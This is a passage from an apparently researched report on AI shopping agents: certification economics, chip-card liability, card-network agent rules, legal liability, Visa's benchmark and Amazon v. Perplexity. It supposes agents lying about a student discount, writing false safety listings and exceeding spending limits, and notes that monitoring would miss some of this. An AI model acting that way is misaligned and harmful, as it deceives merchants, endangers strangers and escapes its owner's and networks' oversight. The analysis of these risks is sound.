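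The comparison is rough, because the estimate leaves out false claims by cardholders and attempts that banks declined, and because cheap agents might attempt fraud far more often than people do. Still, the unlawful share would have to rise to nearly 40 times that rate before a shop with these margins refused uncertified agents to protect itself.

A business with more to lose would refuse uncertified agents even if far fewer of them were unlawful. A payment company that also earns $8 on an honest customer, but risks a $50,000 penalty for an unlawful one, could tolerate only about one unlawful agent in 6,250. Financial companies therefore have the strongest reason to refuse uncertified agents, although they may refuse all outside agents if they can't reliably tell which ones are lawful.

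### Lemons, unravelling and the problem of starting

The economist George Akerlof analysed a related problem in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon"), but buyers know only the average quality of used cars. They offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars think the price too low and withdraw, which makes the average worse. Buyers then offer even less, and eventually almost all the cars for sale may be lemons.

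The shop is in the same position as Akerlof's buyers, because it knows how uncertified agents behave on average but not which ones will cheat. Like those buyers, it could change its price instead of refusing. If a tenth of uncertified agents were unlawful, the shop would break even by adding $5.33 to the price it charges them. But this surcharge would drive away some honest owners, while an owner who intends to reverse the payment wouldn't mind it. The unlawful share would then rise above a tenth, and the shop would need a larger surcharge.

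Certification gives honest owners another way to leave the uncertified group. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers on disclosure that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers will assume the worst of those who don't. The best sellers disclose first. Buyers then lower their opinion of the rest, so the next best disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by disclosing.

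Suppose that four equal groups of agents cheat the shop in 0, 2, 4 and 14 per cent of their purchases, and that a certificate states an agent's rate. The average is 5 per cent, below the limit of 6.25, so the shop accepts everyone. If the first group, a quarter of all agents, gets certificates, the average for the rest rises to 6.7 per cent and the shop refuses uncertified agents. The groups with rates of 2 and 4 per cent now have a reason to get certificates too, because the shop will accept them if they do. Only the group with a rate of 14 per cent stays uncertified.

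The example doesn't explain why the first group would get certified. As long as the shop accepts every agent at the same price, an honest owner would pay for a certificate and gain nothing from it. The shop has little reason to subsidise certificates either. In the example with 1,000 agents, the first 680 certificates save it nothing, because it still serves the same 20 unlawful agents. A market in which no agent is certified and shops accept them all can therefore last indefinitely, even if all the honest owners and all the shops would be better off with certificates.

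Unravelling can also stop partway. Some honest owners will stay uncertified because the test costs too much or they value their privacy. If at least 300 of them do, the shop keeps accepting uncertified agents, including the 20 unlawful ones.

An outside push could get a market past this point. For example, suppliers that had their agents certified to win government orders could show the same certificate to other customers. Or a card network could change the rules on who bears a loss, which would raise *L* for every merchant that doesn't take a precaution.

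### Harm that the merchant's calculation leaves out

The *L* in the rule is the merchant's own loss. Suppose the charger firm's agent orders 4,000 stickers with a false safety mark from an online print shop, to put on the chargers that failed their test. The firm pays on time and never disputes the charge. If the chargers start fires, they burn the homes of people who have never dealt with the print shop. Unless the law holds the print shop responsible for the stickers, the shop's *L* is zero, and it profits from accepting such orders even if every uncertified agent is unlawful.

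A business's own loss from unlawful sales can be far smaller than the total loss. Suppose each of the power-bank shop's 20 unlawful sales in 1,000 also causes $10,000 of harm to strangers. The shop still earns $5,440 by accepting everyone, while strangers lose $200,000. If the shop had to count everyone's losses, its limit would fall from 6.25 per cent of sales to 8/10,128, or about 0.08 per cent.

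A counterparty may even gain from the offence, as a rival seller does in a price-fixing agreement. *L* is then negative, and the counterparty does better dealing with an unlawful agent than with a lawful one.

### Moving the loss: US chip cards in October 2015

The United States has tried one large change in *L*. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data at every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes the card much harder to counterfeit. But chips help only if banks put them in cards and shops have terminals that read them. Shops had little reason to buy new terminals as long as the issuing banks bore most of the losses from counterfeit cards.

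In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that liability for fraud in shops would move from issuers to merchants on 1 October 2015, according to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, by Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, explains that merchants became liable for counterfeit use of chip cards only if they had not adopted terminals that could read them. (EMV is the chip standard, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.) If a physical shop without a chip terminal sold the $108 power bank to someone with a counterfeit card, its *L* rose from close to zero to about $120.

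Merchants adopted chip cards quickly once the date had passed. In September 2015, after at least three years' notice, 392,000 US merchant locations accepted them. That number rose to more than 1.6 million a year later, or 36 per cent of storefronts (Visa, 2016), to more than 2.7 million, or 59 per cent, in December 2017 (Visa, 2017), and to more than 3.7 million, or 80 per cent, by June 2019 (Visa, 2019). Over the same period the number of Visa chip cards in the country grew from 159 million to 521 million.

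Shops that kept their old card terminals may have had too little to lose from fraud to replace them. Gerdes and colleagues put fraud on in-person card payments in 2015 at $12.17 per $10,000 of sales. At that rate, a shop that took $200,000 a year by card would have faced about $240 of fraud, only part of it from counterfeit cards. A new terminal may well have cost more.

It is harder to establish how much the change reduced fraud. Visa reports that the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87 per cent between September 2015 and March 2019 at merchants that had completed the upgrade, and by 62 per cent at all US merchants. These are Visa's own figures, and it promoted the programme. The 87 per cent figure also covers only locations where at least three quarters of in-person payments were made with a chip card at a chip terminal, and criminals may have moved from those shops to others.

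Some fraud seems to have moved online, where chip terminals don't help. Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, as chip payments grew from 3.2 to 26.4 per cent of in-person card payments by value. Remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion over the same period. Total fraud therefore rose by about $400 million, but it hardly changed per $10,000 of card payments, at $13.55 in 2015 and $13.46 in 2016. The Federal Reserve's later report on debit cards also attributes this shift from in-person to remote fraud to the chip.

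Researchers at the Kansas City Fed are less sure. Their May 2025 briefing found no significant increase in the rate of remote fraud on debit cards just after 2015, and a decline from 2017 to 2019. It suggests that criminals had little reason to switch to remote fraud because they could still use counterfeit cards in shops. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi 2025) reports that the counterfeit fraud rate for ordinary debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard did not fall after the change.

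That is hard to reconcile with Visa's 62 per cent. Visa counted dollars of fraud on its own credit and debit cards up to early 2019, whereas Hayashi measured fraud as a share of debit card sales across several networks up to 2021. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. A later Kansas City Fed briefing, from February 2026, shows that the rate of counterfeit fraud on those networks had fallen slightly by 2023, to $8.00 per $10,000 of in-person sales. Total in-person fraud there was still $14.20 per $10,000, compared with $1.00 for cards in Australia and $0.70 in the European Economic Area.

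The evidence that losses shifted between parties is more consistent. For the same debit cards, Hayashi found that in-person fraud losses as a share of sales fell for issuers and rose for merchants and cardholders. The change led most merchants to install a safeguard within four years and reduced banks' losses, but it may have done much less to reduce fraud as a whole.

A similar rule could help certified agents get started. The networks set one date for all shops, so no shop had to wait for others to move first. They could do the same for purchases by agents by making merchants bear the loss whenever they accept an agent without a certificate. But merchants mostly responded to the 2015 rule by buying a terminal, and could still serve customers whose cards had no chip. To avoid the loss under a rule about agents, they would have to turn customers away, which costs more in lost sales.

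Checking a card with the new terminals was also easier than testing whether an agent follows the law would be. A terminal can confirm within seconds that a chip is genuine, but it can't detect whether the person holding the card stole it. The 2026 briefing shows that fraud with lost or stolen debit cards kept rising as a share of in-person sales from 2015 to 2023.

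## What payment networks require of AI agents

A card network can block an agent from far more shops than any single merchant can. Mastercard alone connects about 20,000 banks and 200 million merchants, according to iProUP's *Mastercard presentó su plan para los pagos con agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. If the networks admitted only agents that follow the law, an owner who wanted an agent to pay by card would have little choice but to use one. By late 2026, Visa, Mastercard and American Express had all announced conditions for agents, mostly about who runs an agent, what its owner approved and how often its purchases are disputed.

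### One $100 purchase, from registration to dispute

Suppose a shopper tells her agent to buy a cabin suitcase for no more than $100, delivered by Friday. The networks' programmes differ in detail and some parts are unfinished, but the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The company that provides the agent registers with the network, which decides whether the agent may make payments.
2. The shopper adds her card to the agent. Her bank (the issuer) confirms that she is the cardholder, for instance with a fingerprint check on her phone. The network then issues a token, a substitute number that stands for her card, so the agent never has to hold the card number itself.
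3. She approves the instruction: one cabin suitcase, at most $100, by Friday. The provider keeps a record of her approval.
4. The agent visits a shop's website and signs its requests. The shop checks the signature to see whether the network has approved the agent.
5. The agent pays with the token. The network and the issuer check that the token is valid and that the payment fits the shopper's limits, and the issuer approves or declines it.
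6. If the shopper complains later, the issuer compares the instruction she approved with what the agent bought.

Registration and the signature help establish identity, and the recorded instruction and payment limits help establish authority. The dispute process gives the shopper recourse.

These checks catch a wrong price more easily than a wrong product. If the agent tries to pay $140, the issuer can decline, because every card payment states its amount. If the agent picks a suitcase that is too big for the cabin, the payment looks correct, because a card payment usually names the shop and the price but not the size of the goods. American Express plans a service that would send it details of the shopping cart to compare with the customer's instruction. According to American Express's *The next generation of commerce*, that service and the registration of agents were both still under development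 in April 2026.

### How a shop recognises an agent that Visa has approved

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. One aim was to help shops whose bot-detection systems mistakenly block real customers' agents. The protocol uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth and adds three pieces of information for the shop, which Visa (2025) lists as agent intent, consumer recognition and payment information.

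Agent intent indicates that an approved agent is visiting to look up a product's details or buy it. Consumer recognition shows the shop whether the shopper has an account there or has dealt with it before. Payment information is optional, and lets the agent send payment data in a form that suits the shop's checkout. Agent intent covers only the purpose of the visit, not how the agent will behave at the checkout or what the shopper will do with the goods.

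Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that a valid signature confirms the request is authentic, unaltered and from "a trustworthy source". The signature alone can establish the first two, but whether the source is trustworthy depends on how carefully Visa approved the agent, and the guide gives no criteria for approval.

In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, Rubail Birwadker, who leads growth products at Visa, describes the company's approach to Know Your Agent checks. He speaks of a "root of trust" that links an authenticated person or business to the agent, the credential it pays with and the limits of its authority. A merchant could then be fairly sure that a real cardholder had sent the agent to buy something.

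In June 2026, Visa announced an Agentic Directory of agents and merchants that it has verified as legitimate. Visa (2026) explains that agents also need to know which shops are genuine, since a fake shop can cheat an honest agent. An agent that Visa removed from the directory could lose its standing at every shop that consults it. At the same event, Visa presented an "Agent Score", which rates how easily agents can use merchants' websites and does not rate the agents themselves.

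### Mastercard's tokens and its record of intent

Mastercard launched a similar programme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. Its main component is the agentic token, which lets an agent pay within the permissions the consumer has set. Every payment is traceable to a particular agent, according to FinAi News' *Mastercard chief digital officer on scaling its Agent Pay solution*. The shop and the issuer can also see from the token that an agent made the purchase.

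That label is useful because existing fraud checks don't work well on agents. Banks and shops have trained their systems on human habits, such as the devices people use and the times when they shop. In The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*, Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services, warns that agents' methodical behaviour will set off more and more false alarms. A bank that knows a shopper is an agent can apply different rules.

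Verifiable Intent is Mastercard's version of the record in step 3. It covers the consumer's identity, the instructions and limits she gave the agent, her consent, and what the agent did. *Strategic talk with Mastercard at MPE 2026* (Vorniceanu, 2026) reports that cryptography protects the whole record and that the parties to a dispute see only the parts relevant to them. If the consumer denied ordering a suitcase, the shop could point to her signed approval without learning what else she had asked the agent to buy.

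In June 2026, Mastercard added Agent Pay for Machines, a product for businesses whose agents make frequent small payments without a human at the point of payment. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for Machines*, a business can write spending rules that the system enforces automatically. The charger firm could, for example, let its agent spend €200 a month on translating its listings, and a payment that took the total above that would fail. The translation service would see that the agent acts for the firm.

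The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within a business's limits on what it could buy and how much it could spend. Those limits would not stop the charger firm's agent from paying for an accurate translation of a false safety claim.

In December 2026, iProUP reported three conditions that Mastercard sets for AI platforms. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, said companies such as OpenAI must accept the same rules as the rest of the financial system and may not add a fee or capture data. The platforms must also pay with agentic tokens instead of virtual card numbers, and Mastercard will monitor how their agents perform.

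Banks and payment companies generate virtual card numbers for online purchases, often for a single use. If an agent pays with one, the shop may see what looks like an ordinary card, and Lambert objected that this hides who is behind the purchase. He said Mastercard had moved entirely to agentic tokens the week before. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard, on a call with investors earlier that autumn, had described virtual numbers as a bridge that payment processors had chosen and that it would not support.

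Mastercard monitors each agent's fraud rate, the share of its payments that banks approve, and the number of complaints. In Business Standard's *In an AI world, compromised security will lead to fraud*, Matthew Driver of Mastercard says the company monitors 18 or 19 variables, including changes in the underlying model, "toxicity and behaviour", and a rise in disputes. Mastercard will restrict agents that fall short of the performance requirements, and they also face a review and possibly penalties.

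### Visa's requirements for companies that provide agents

Visa released a framework for purchases by agents on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360. Mondaq summarises what Visa requires of a provider, meaning the platform through which users place orders with an agent. The provider must

- register with the network,
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction,
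- enforce controls on transactions that match what the user delegated, and
- keep records, including the details of each transaction.

In the suitcase example, the provider would have to confirm that the instruction came from the shopper, save it, and stop the agent from paying more than $100. A provider that saved the instruction but let the agent spend $140 would meet its duty to keep records but not its duty to enforce controls.

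Mondaq describes the purpose of these requirements as a "defensible chain of authorization", or evidence that each payment can be traced to something the user approved. A provider that complies is likely to avoid fines from the network, but its users can still sue it for breach of contract or for letting the agent exceed its authority.

### What is compulsory and what is still a test

Visa runs a testing programme called Agentic Ready, in which banks test purchases made by AI agents with live cards at real merchants. The banks check that they can enrol a card, replace its number with a token, authenticate the customer and authorise the payment, according to Visa. By November 2026, more than 175 issuers in 45 markets were taking part. That month, Visa opened the programme to merchants, acquirers and other companies involved in accepting payments, starting with more than 140 participants, according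 to The Paypers.

These numbers show how many companies are preparing for agents, but not how many turn away unapproved ones. Visa presents the programme as help for businesses that want to prepare, and does not require them to join before accepting agents' payments. The binding requirements apply mostly to the companies that provide agents.

| Requirement or programme | Who it concerns | Status in late 2026 |
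|---|---|---|
| Visa's duties to register, authenticate instructions, enforce controls and keep records | Providers of agent payments | Compulsory |
| Mastercard's switch from virtual card numbers to agentic tokens | AI platforms | Compulsory, according to Lambert |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Shops that want to recognise approved agents | Available; shops may choose to use it |
| Visa's Agentic Ready | Banks, merchants and payment companies | Voluntary testing |
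| American Express's agent registration | Providers of agents | Under development in April 2026 |

AI agents have begun to buy real goods. In July 2026, Visa (2026) announced that agents had made purchases on independent merchants' websites in several European countries, whereas earlier trials had used controlled storefronts. In November, Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, reported that an agent had bought a cup of coffee on a consumer's recorded instructions.

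Agent purchase volumes are still small. In December 2025, Visa had completed only hundreds of agent purchases, though Visa (2025) predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to buy things by the 2026 holiday season. Gaurang Shah, a Mastercard executive, said in September 2026 that consumers were "definitely stopping at the recommendations", according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard* (2026). That autumn, Mastercard's chief executive told investors that the numbers were rising every week but were not yet significant overall. Vorniceanu's report that 99 per cent of issuers can support Mastercard's agentic tokens is therefore little evidence of how many of the banks' customers use them.

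The compulsory rules also can't easily cover agents that people run on their home computers. An owner can give the agent an ordinary card number and let it fill in the checkout form as a person would. The shop and the card issuer may see a normal online purchase. No registered provider has checked the instruction or kept a record, and no token shows that an agent was involved. Mastercard's rejection of virtual card numbers blocks a similar method for large platforms, but it can't easily stop an owner from using a real card. Banks could restrict customers from giving their card details to agents, as Mondaq notes, but they would still have to detect when a customer had done it.

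### Who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate

Suppose the provider's controls fail and the agent buys a $140 suitcase despite the shopper's $100 limit. In the United States, the result depends on how she paid.

With a debit card, the shopper would probably bear the loss. Regulation E, the federal rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, presumes that she authorised a payment if she gave the agent the means to make it. According to Mondaq, this holds even if the agent went beyond what she intended. She has a better claim against her bank if she had already told it that the agent no longer had her permission, or if the bank broke its own security procedures.

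A consumer who pays by credit card has more ways to get her money back. Regulation Z treats the payment as authorised if her agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, and apparent authority arguably covers an agent that overspends. But she may also dispute a purchase because she did not accept the goods or because they did not arrive as agreed. If the issuer finds for her after a reasonable investigation, it must credit her account, and in practice the shop bears the loss.

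The shop could lose $140 because of a mistake by an agent it did not choose. Mondaq warns that a customer who simply dislikes what the agent bought has an incentive to report a failed delivery. A shop with many such disputes risks penalties from its acquirer or the loss of its card service. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the agent's provider, but smaller ones rarely have the bargaining power.

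Businesses have less protection. State laws on wire transfers and commercial payment orders let a bank and its customer agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. If a US importer's agent sends a supplier $30,000 instead of $3,000, and the order passes the agreed checks, the importer can't recover the difference from its bank. It would have to ask the supplier for the money or sue the agent's provider.

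It is unclear whether a user would win such a case against a provider. No statute settles the question, so courts would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In Mondaq's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could argue that he obviously wanted a connection he could catch, and the provider could answer that he never said so.

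European Union law gives more weight to the payer's consent. Under the second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and her bank must normally refund an unauthorised one by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen card, and all of it if she was grossly negligent. A record showing that someone used the card correctly does not necessarily prove that she consented.

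A European shopper with a €100 limit could therefore argue that she never agreed to pay €140. Her bank could reply that by approving the agent's token, she consented in advance to whatever the agent bought with it. The directive was not written with AI agents in mind, and it is uncertain which side would win. Visa says its live purchases in Europe met regulatory requirements there, but its announcement concerns how customers prove their identity and does not address this question.

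In April 2026, American Express promised that "in the future" it would bear some of these losses itself by protecting customers from charges caused by registered agents' errors. According to its published terms, the cover will apply to credit cards it issues in the United States. For a purchase to qualify, the agent must have sent American Express an instruction that the customer authenticated, and the purchase must differ from that instruction. The customer must first try to return the goods, if possible.

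The cover would include the $140 suitcase because anyone can compare its price with the $100 limit. If the shopper had asked for the "best" suitcase, American Express could refuse the claim, since its terms list that word as an example of an instruction too subjective to verify. The company is better placed than most to make such a promise because, as it points out, it acts as issuer, network and acquirer. It therefore sees the whole transaction, whereas a payment through Visa usually involves at least two banks.

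Luke Gebb, who heads innovation at American Express, gave Fortune (2026) a commercial reason for the offer. He expects agents to make fewer mistakes over time, and expects customers who trust them to buy more through the network. The offer gives owners a reason to pick a registered agent, so a counterparty's conditions can influence an owner's choice. It may also give merchants less reason to demand further assurance, since a registered agent's mistakes would cost them less.

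Mastercard seems less generous, at least to customers who give an agent the wrong instructions. According to iProUP, Lambert asked banks to tell customers plainly that they are responsible for mistakes in those instructions. Karen Webster, the chief executive of PYMNTS, told Shah that consumers expect protection whatever happens, while merchants think liability should rest with the agent's provider ("whoever the agent broker is").

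### Whether any of these rules require lawful conduct

Suppose instead that the agent stays within its limit. The shop's normal price for the suitcase is $125, but students get a 20 per cent discount. The agent ticks a box falsely declaring that the shopper is a student, and pays $100.

The agent has a valid registration, signature and token. The price is within the limit, and the shopper gets the suitcase she asked for by Friday. The shop has lost $25 through a false statement, and could probably cancel the sale if it found out. But none of the six steps in the purchase would reveal the lie, and American Express's cover would not apply because the purchase matches the instruction.

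Monitoring would probably miss it too, because complaints usually come from cardholders, and this cardholder has saved $25. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases a month and lies about a discount in 1,000 of them, while 20 customers complain about late parcels. Its complaint rate is 0.2 per cent, the same as if it had never lied. An honest agent might have a higher rate if some of its customers complained about paying more.

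Monitoring works better against an agent that falsely claims parcels never arrived, because each false claim adds to its dispute count. Mastercard could notice the pattern and restrict the agent. The networks' rules therefore give an unconstrained agent some reason to avoid offences that lead to disputed payments, but much less reason to avoid other offences.

The closest thing to a rule on conduct is a plan that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced on 10 September 2026. They want their Know Your Agent checks to work together, so that an agent that has passed one network's checks doesn't have to repeat all of them for the next. According to Ant International (2026), each agent would be linked to a validated operator, cardholder or business, and assessed against "security and behavioral requirements to ensure it operates as expected". The networks would then monitor its transactions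 continuously.

Behavioural requirements could include obedience to the law, but the announcement does not define them or mention unlawful conduct outside the payment. If an agent only has to operate as its user expects, it could meet the requirements by writing false listings for a manager who wants unsafe stock cleared by any means. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, says in the announcement that the checks should verify that an agent's actions "reflect the user's intent". An agent that carries out a user's unlawful intent passes that test.

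The plan is at an early stage. The companies said they had begun to collaborate and would explore common principles, but they gave no date for a finished framework. Reuters also reported that each network will keep its own approval process. Part of the work will go through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank. That gives a regulator a chance to ask for more than the companies would choose themselves.

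Ant International already has a more flexible tool, the Agent Trust Rating, which it announced in April 2026. The rating assesses whether an agent is trustworthy and controls how much it may do without a human. Ant International calls the rating dynamic, so an agent could presumably gain or lose freedom as its record changes. Such a rating could take into account evidence that an agent follows the law, so the network would not have to choose between admitting the agent fully and refusing it. However, Ant International describes the rating as a way to manage risk, and an agent whose offences harm only strangers may pose little risk to a payment company.

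Visa and Mastercard's older rules forbid merchants and acquirers from putting illegal transactions through their systems, and the networks can penalise an acquirer whose merchants do so. Visa explains that its rules bind the financial institutions that are its clients, while a merchant's duties come through the agreement with its acquirer. If the charger firm sells chargers with a false safety mark, its acquirer may face a penalty and drop the firm as a customer, whether an employee or an agent wrote the listing.

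This gives an acquirer another reason, besides chargebacks, to care whether a merchant's agent follows the law. But the ban covers only the sale that the card pays for, not offences such as price-fixing. The suitcase is a lawful product, and the shop, which would be held responsible for an illegal sale, is the victim here. The shopper's own contract with her bank probably forbids her to buy illegal goods, but is unlikely to cover false claims about discounts.

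The older bans also differ from a demand for law-following agents because a network usually punishes an illegal sale after someone has discovered it, and doesn't ask the merchant beforehand for evidence that its agent would refuse an unlawful order. Lambert insists that AI platforms accept the same rules as everyone else in finance. That might extend these bans to the companies that provide agents, although his examples were fees and data.

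The networks could demand more. They can refuse to register an agent, withdraw its tokens or remove it from a directory, and a common rule would apply to all shops at once, as the chip-card deadline did. But they earn money when people buy things, and an offence that leads to no dispute or fine costs them nothing. A network that refused every agent willing to lie about a discount would lose its fees on all those agents' purchases, including those made without lying.

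### What Visa's shopping benchmark measures

In November 2026, Visa published a test of how well AI models shop, with results that could be mistaken for a measure of trustworthiness. Twenty-two models from 12 companies each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times, for a total of 990 runs. The models failed 42.8 per cent of the runs, and individual models' pass rates ranged from 28.9 to 82.2 per cent. The models were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task only 34.2 per cent of the time.

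In one task, a customer wants a television. She mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership she holds with a supplier. She doesn't volunteer her budget or the fact that the television must suit her family's videos and her games. To pass, the model must learn all of these requirements by talking with her and then buy a television that meets them, or buy nothing if none does. A model that guesses correctly without asking enough questions fails.

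About 54 per cent of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, or roughly 230 of all 990 runs. Some of these purchases were unsuitable, and in others the model had too little information about the customer to justify its choice. This matters to merchants because a customer who receives the wrong television is likely to return it or dispute the charge. Such purchases are also one reason American Express's offer to cover agents' errors could be expensive at first.

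The benchmark scores models on how well they meet the customer's needs, and its published criteria for a pass do not mention the law. A model fails if it forgets to ask about the budget, but one that asks every question and finds the right television would pass even if it would lie about a student discount at the checkout. Visa describes the benchmark as research that complements its payment programmes, so a low score does not keep an agent off the network.

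Visa plans to extend the test to checkout, payment and placing orders, where an agent has more chances to make false declarations. The rule that a model should sometimes buy nothing could also help test whether models follow the law. Visa could add a task in which the only product that meets the customer's needs is illegal for her to buy, and pass only the models that decline to buy it.

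## Which agents marketplaces, websites and other agents' operators turn away

Marketplaces and other websites can turn away an agent before it reaches the checkout, even if a card network has approved it, and some already do. These refusals are evidence of demand for certified agents only if the sites would have let the same agents in with a certificate of law-following.

### What Amazon, eBay and Shopify require of outside agents

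Amazon has separate terms for agents. According to ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, an agent must identify itself in every web request with a label such as "Agent/AmazonAgent" and may not hide that it is automated. It also may not use any Amazon service "if we have requested that the Agent refrain" from doing so.

An agent can meet the first condition through its own conduct, but the second depends on Amazon, which may turn away even an agent that identifies itself correctly. In practice, Amazon does not let any outside agent shop in its web store, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*.

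Sellers' agents, such as the one that writes the charger firm's listings, face similar rules. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* introduced an Agent Policy for them. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*, an agent must identify itself as automated, comply with the policy, and stop its access when Amazon asks. An agent that identifies itself on every visit can still post a false safety claim, which Amazon would have to discover and punish under its ordinary rules for sellers.

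eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026 to ban agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, added a similar notice to those shops' instructions for bots in 2025. A human review would catch the $140 suitcase, because the shopper would see the price before she paid. It would not catch the false student discount if she was happy to save $25.

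Shopify also lets some agents connect directly. TechCentral.ie reports that Muse, an agent Meta launched in September 2026, can connect this way to Shopify, Ticketmaster and Gmail. An agent with such a connection doesn't have to pose as a person on the website.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI startup, is the main test of whether a shopper's permission entitles an agent to access a marketplace. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of each page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

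Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, about a year after first asking it to keep its agents out. Perplexity had agreed but later sent them again, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). The complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet assistant was shopping on a person's behalf, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Comet did not identify itself in its user-agent string, the label that software sends when it requests a web page. If it had, Amazon could have used that label to block it.

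The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The federal act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A victim can sue if the resulting losses total at least $5,000 in a year.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the case went on. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under this reasoning, a user's permission is not enough. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order during the appeal.

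On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on how the hacking law applies to agents. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned as follows.

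1. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The assistant is a tool, so the court had to decide who was using it to enter Amazon's computers.
2. Comet runs on the customer's own machine, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entry. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon.
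3. Courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading could also have made its customers accomplices to a federal crime for using a shopping assistant.

The court also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon's witnesses had said that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method. The court considered this harm rather abstract, and was just as unsure how far shoppers would hold the assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks in Amazon's expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

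This ruling does not give shoppers a right to shop through an agent. Because the court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, it did not decide whose permission would have counted. Smith notes in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. He also leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable on different facts or under other law, such as tort.

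Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

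At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The latest ruling, which came by 1 December, trimmed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The appeals court based its reasoning on how Comet worked on a user's own computer, so a version that works differently could lead to a different result.

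Amazon's terms of service are an awkward substitute for the hacking law because they bind the shopper, not the company that provides the agent. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon at first suspended the accounts of customers who used the assistant, then changed its mind. A marketplace that enforces its terms this way loses customers who may only have wanted to save time.

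### How a website recognises an agent

The simplest control is robots.txt, a public file in which a website lists automated visitors by name and states which pages each may fetch. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* counted the entries in Amazon's file on 22 September 2026. Amazon told 99 named agents, including GoogleAgent-Shopping and crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, to stay off the entire site. The count covers one website and doesn't show how many visits were blocked, since software can ignore the file.

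The file also has no effect on an agent without a name. Meta published no user-agent string for Muse, so Amazon could not list it in the file. Muse operates an ordinary Chromium browser, and Meta said that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon still began blocking Muse on 20 September, 12 days after its launch, so Amazon evidently had another way to recognise the agent.

Websites usually do this with bot-management software. It compares each visitor with people and known bots on traits such as clicking speed, network address and browser settings. The website can then admit the visitor, slow it down, give it a puzzle to solve or block it. Judge Chesney noted that Amazon's employees had spent many hours on tools to detect and block Comet, at a cost of well over $5,000.

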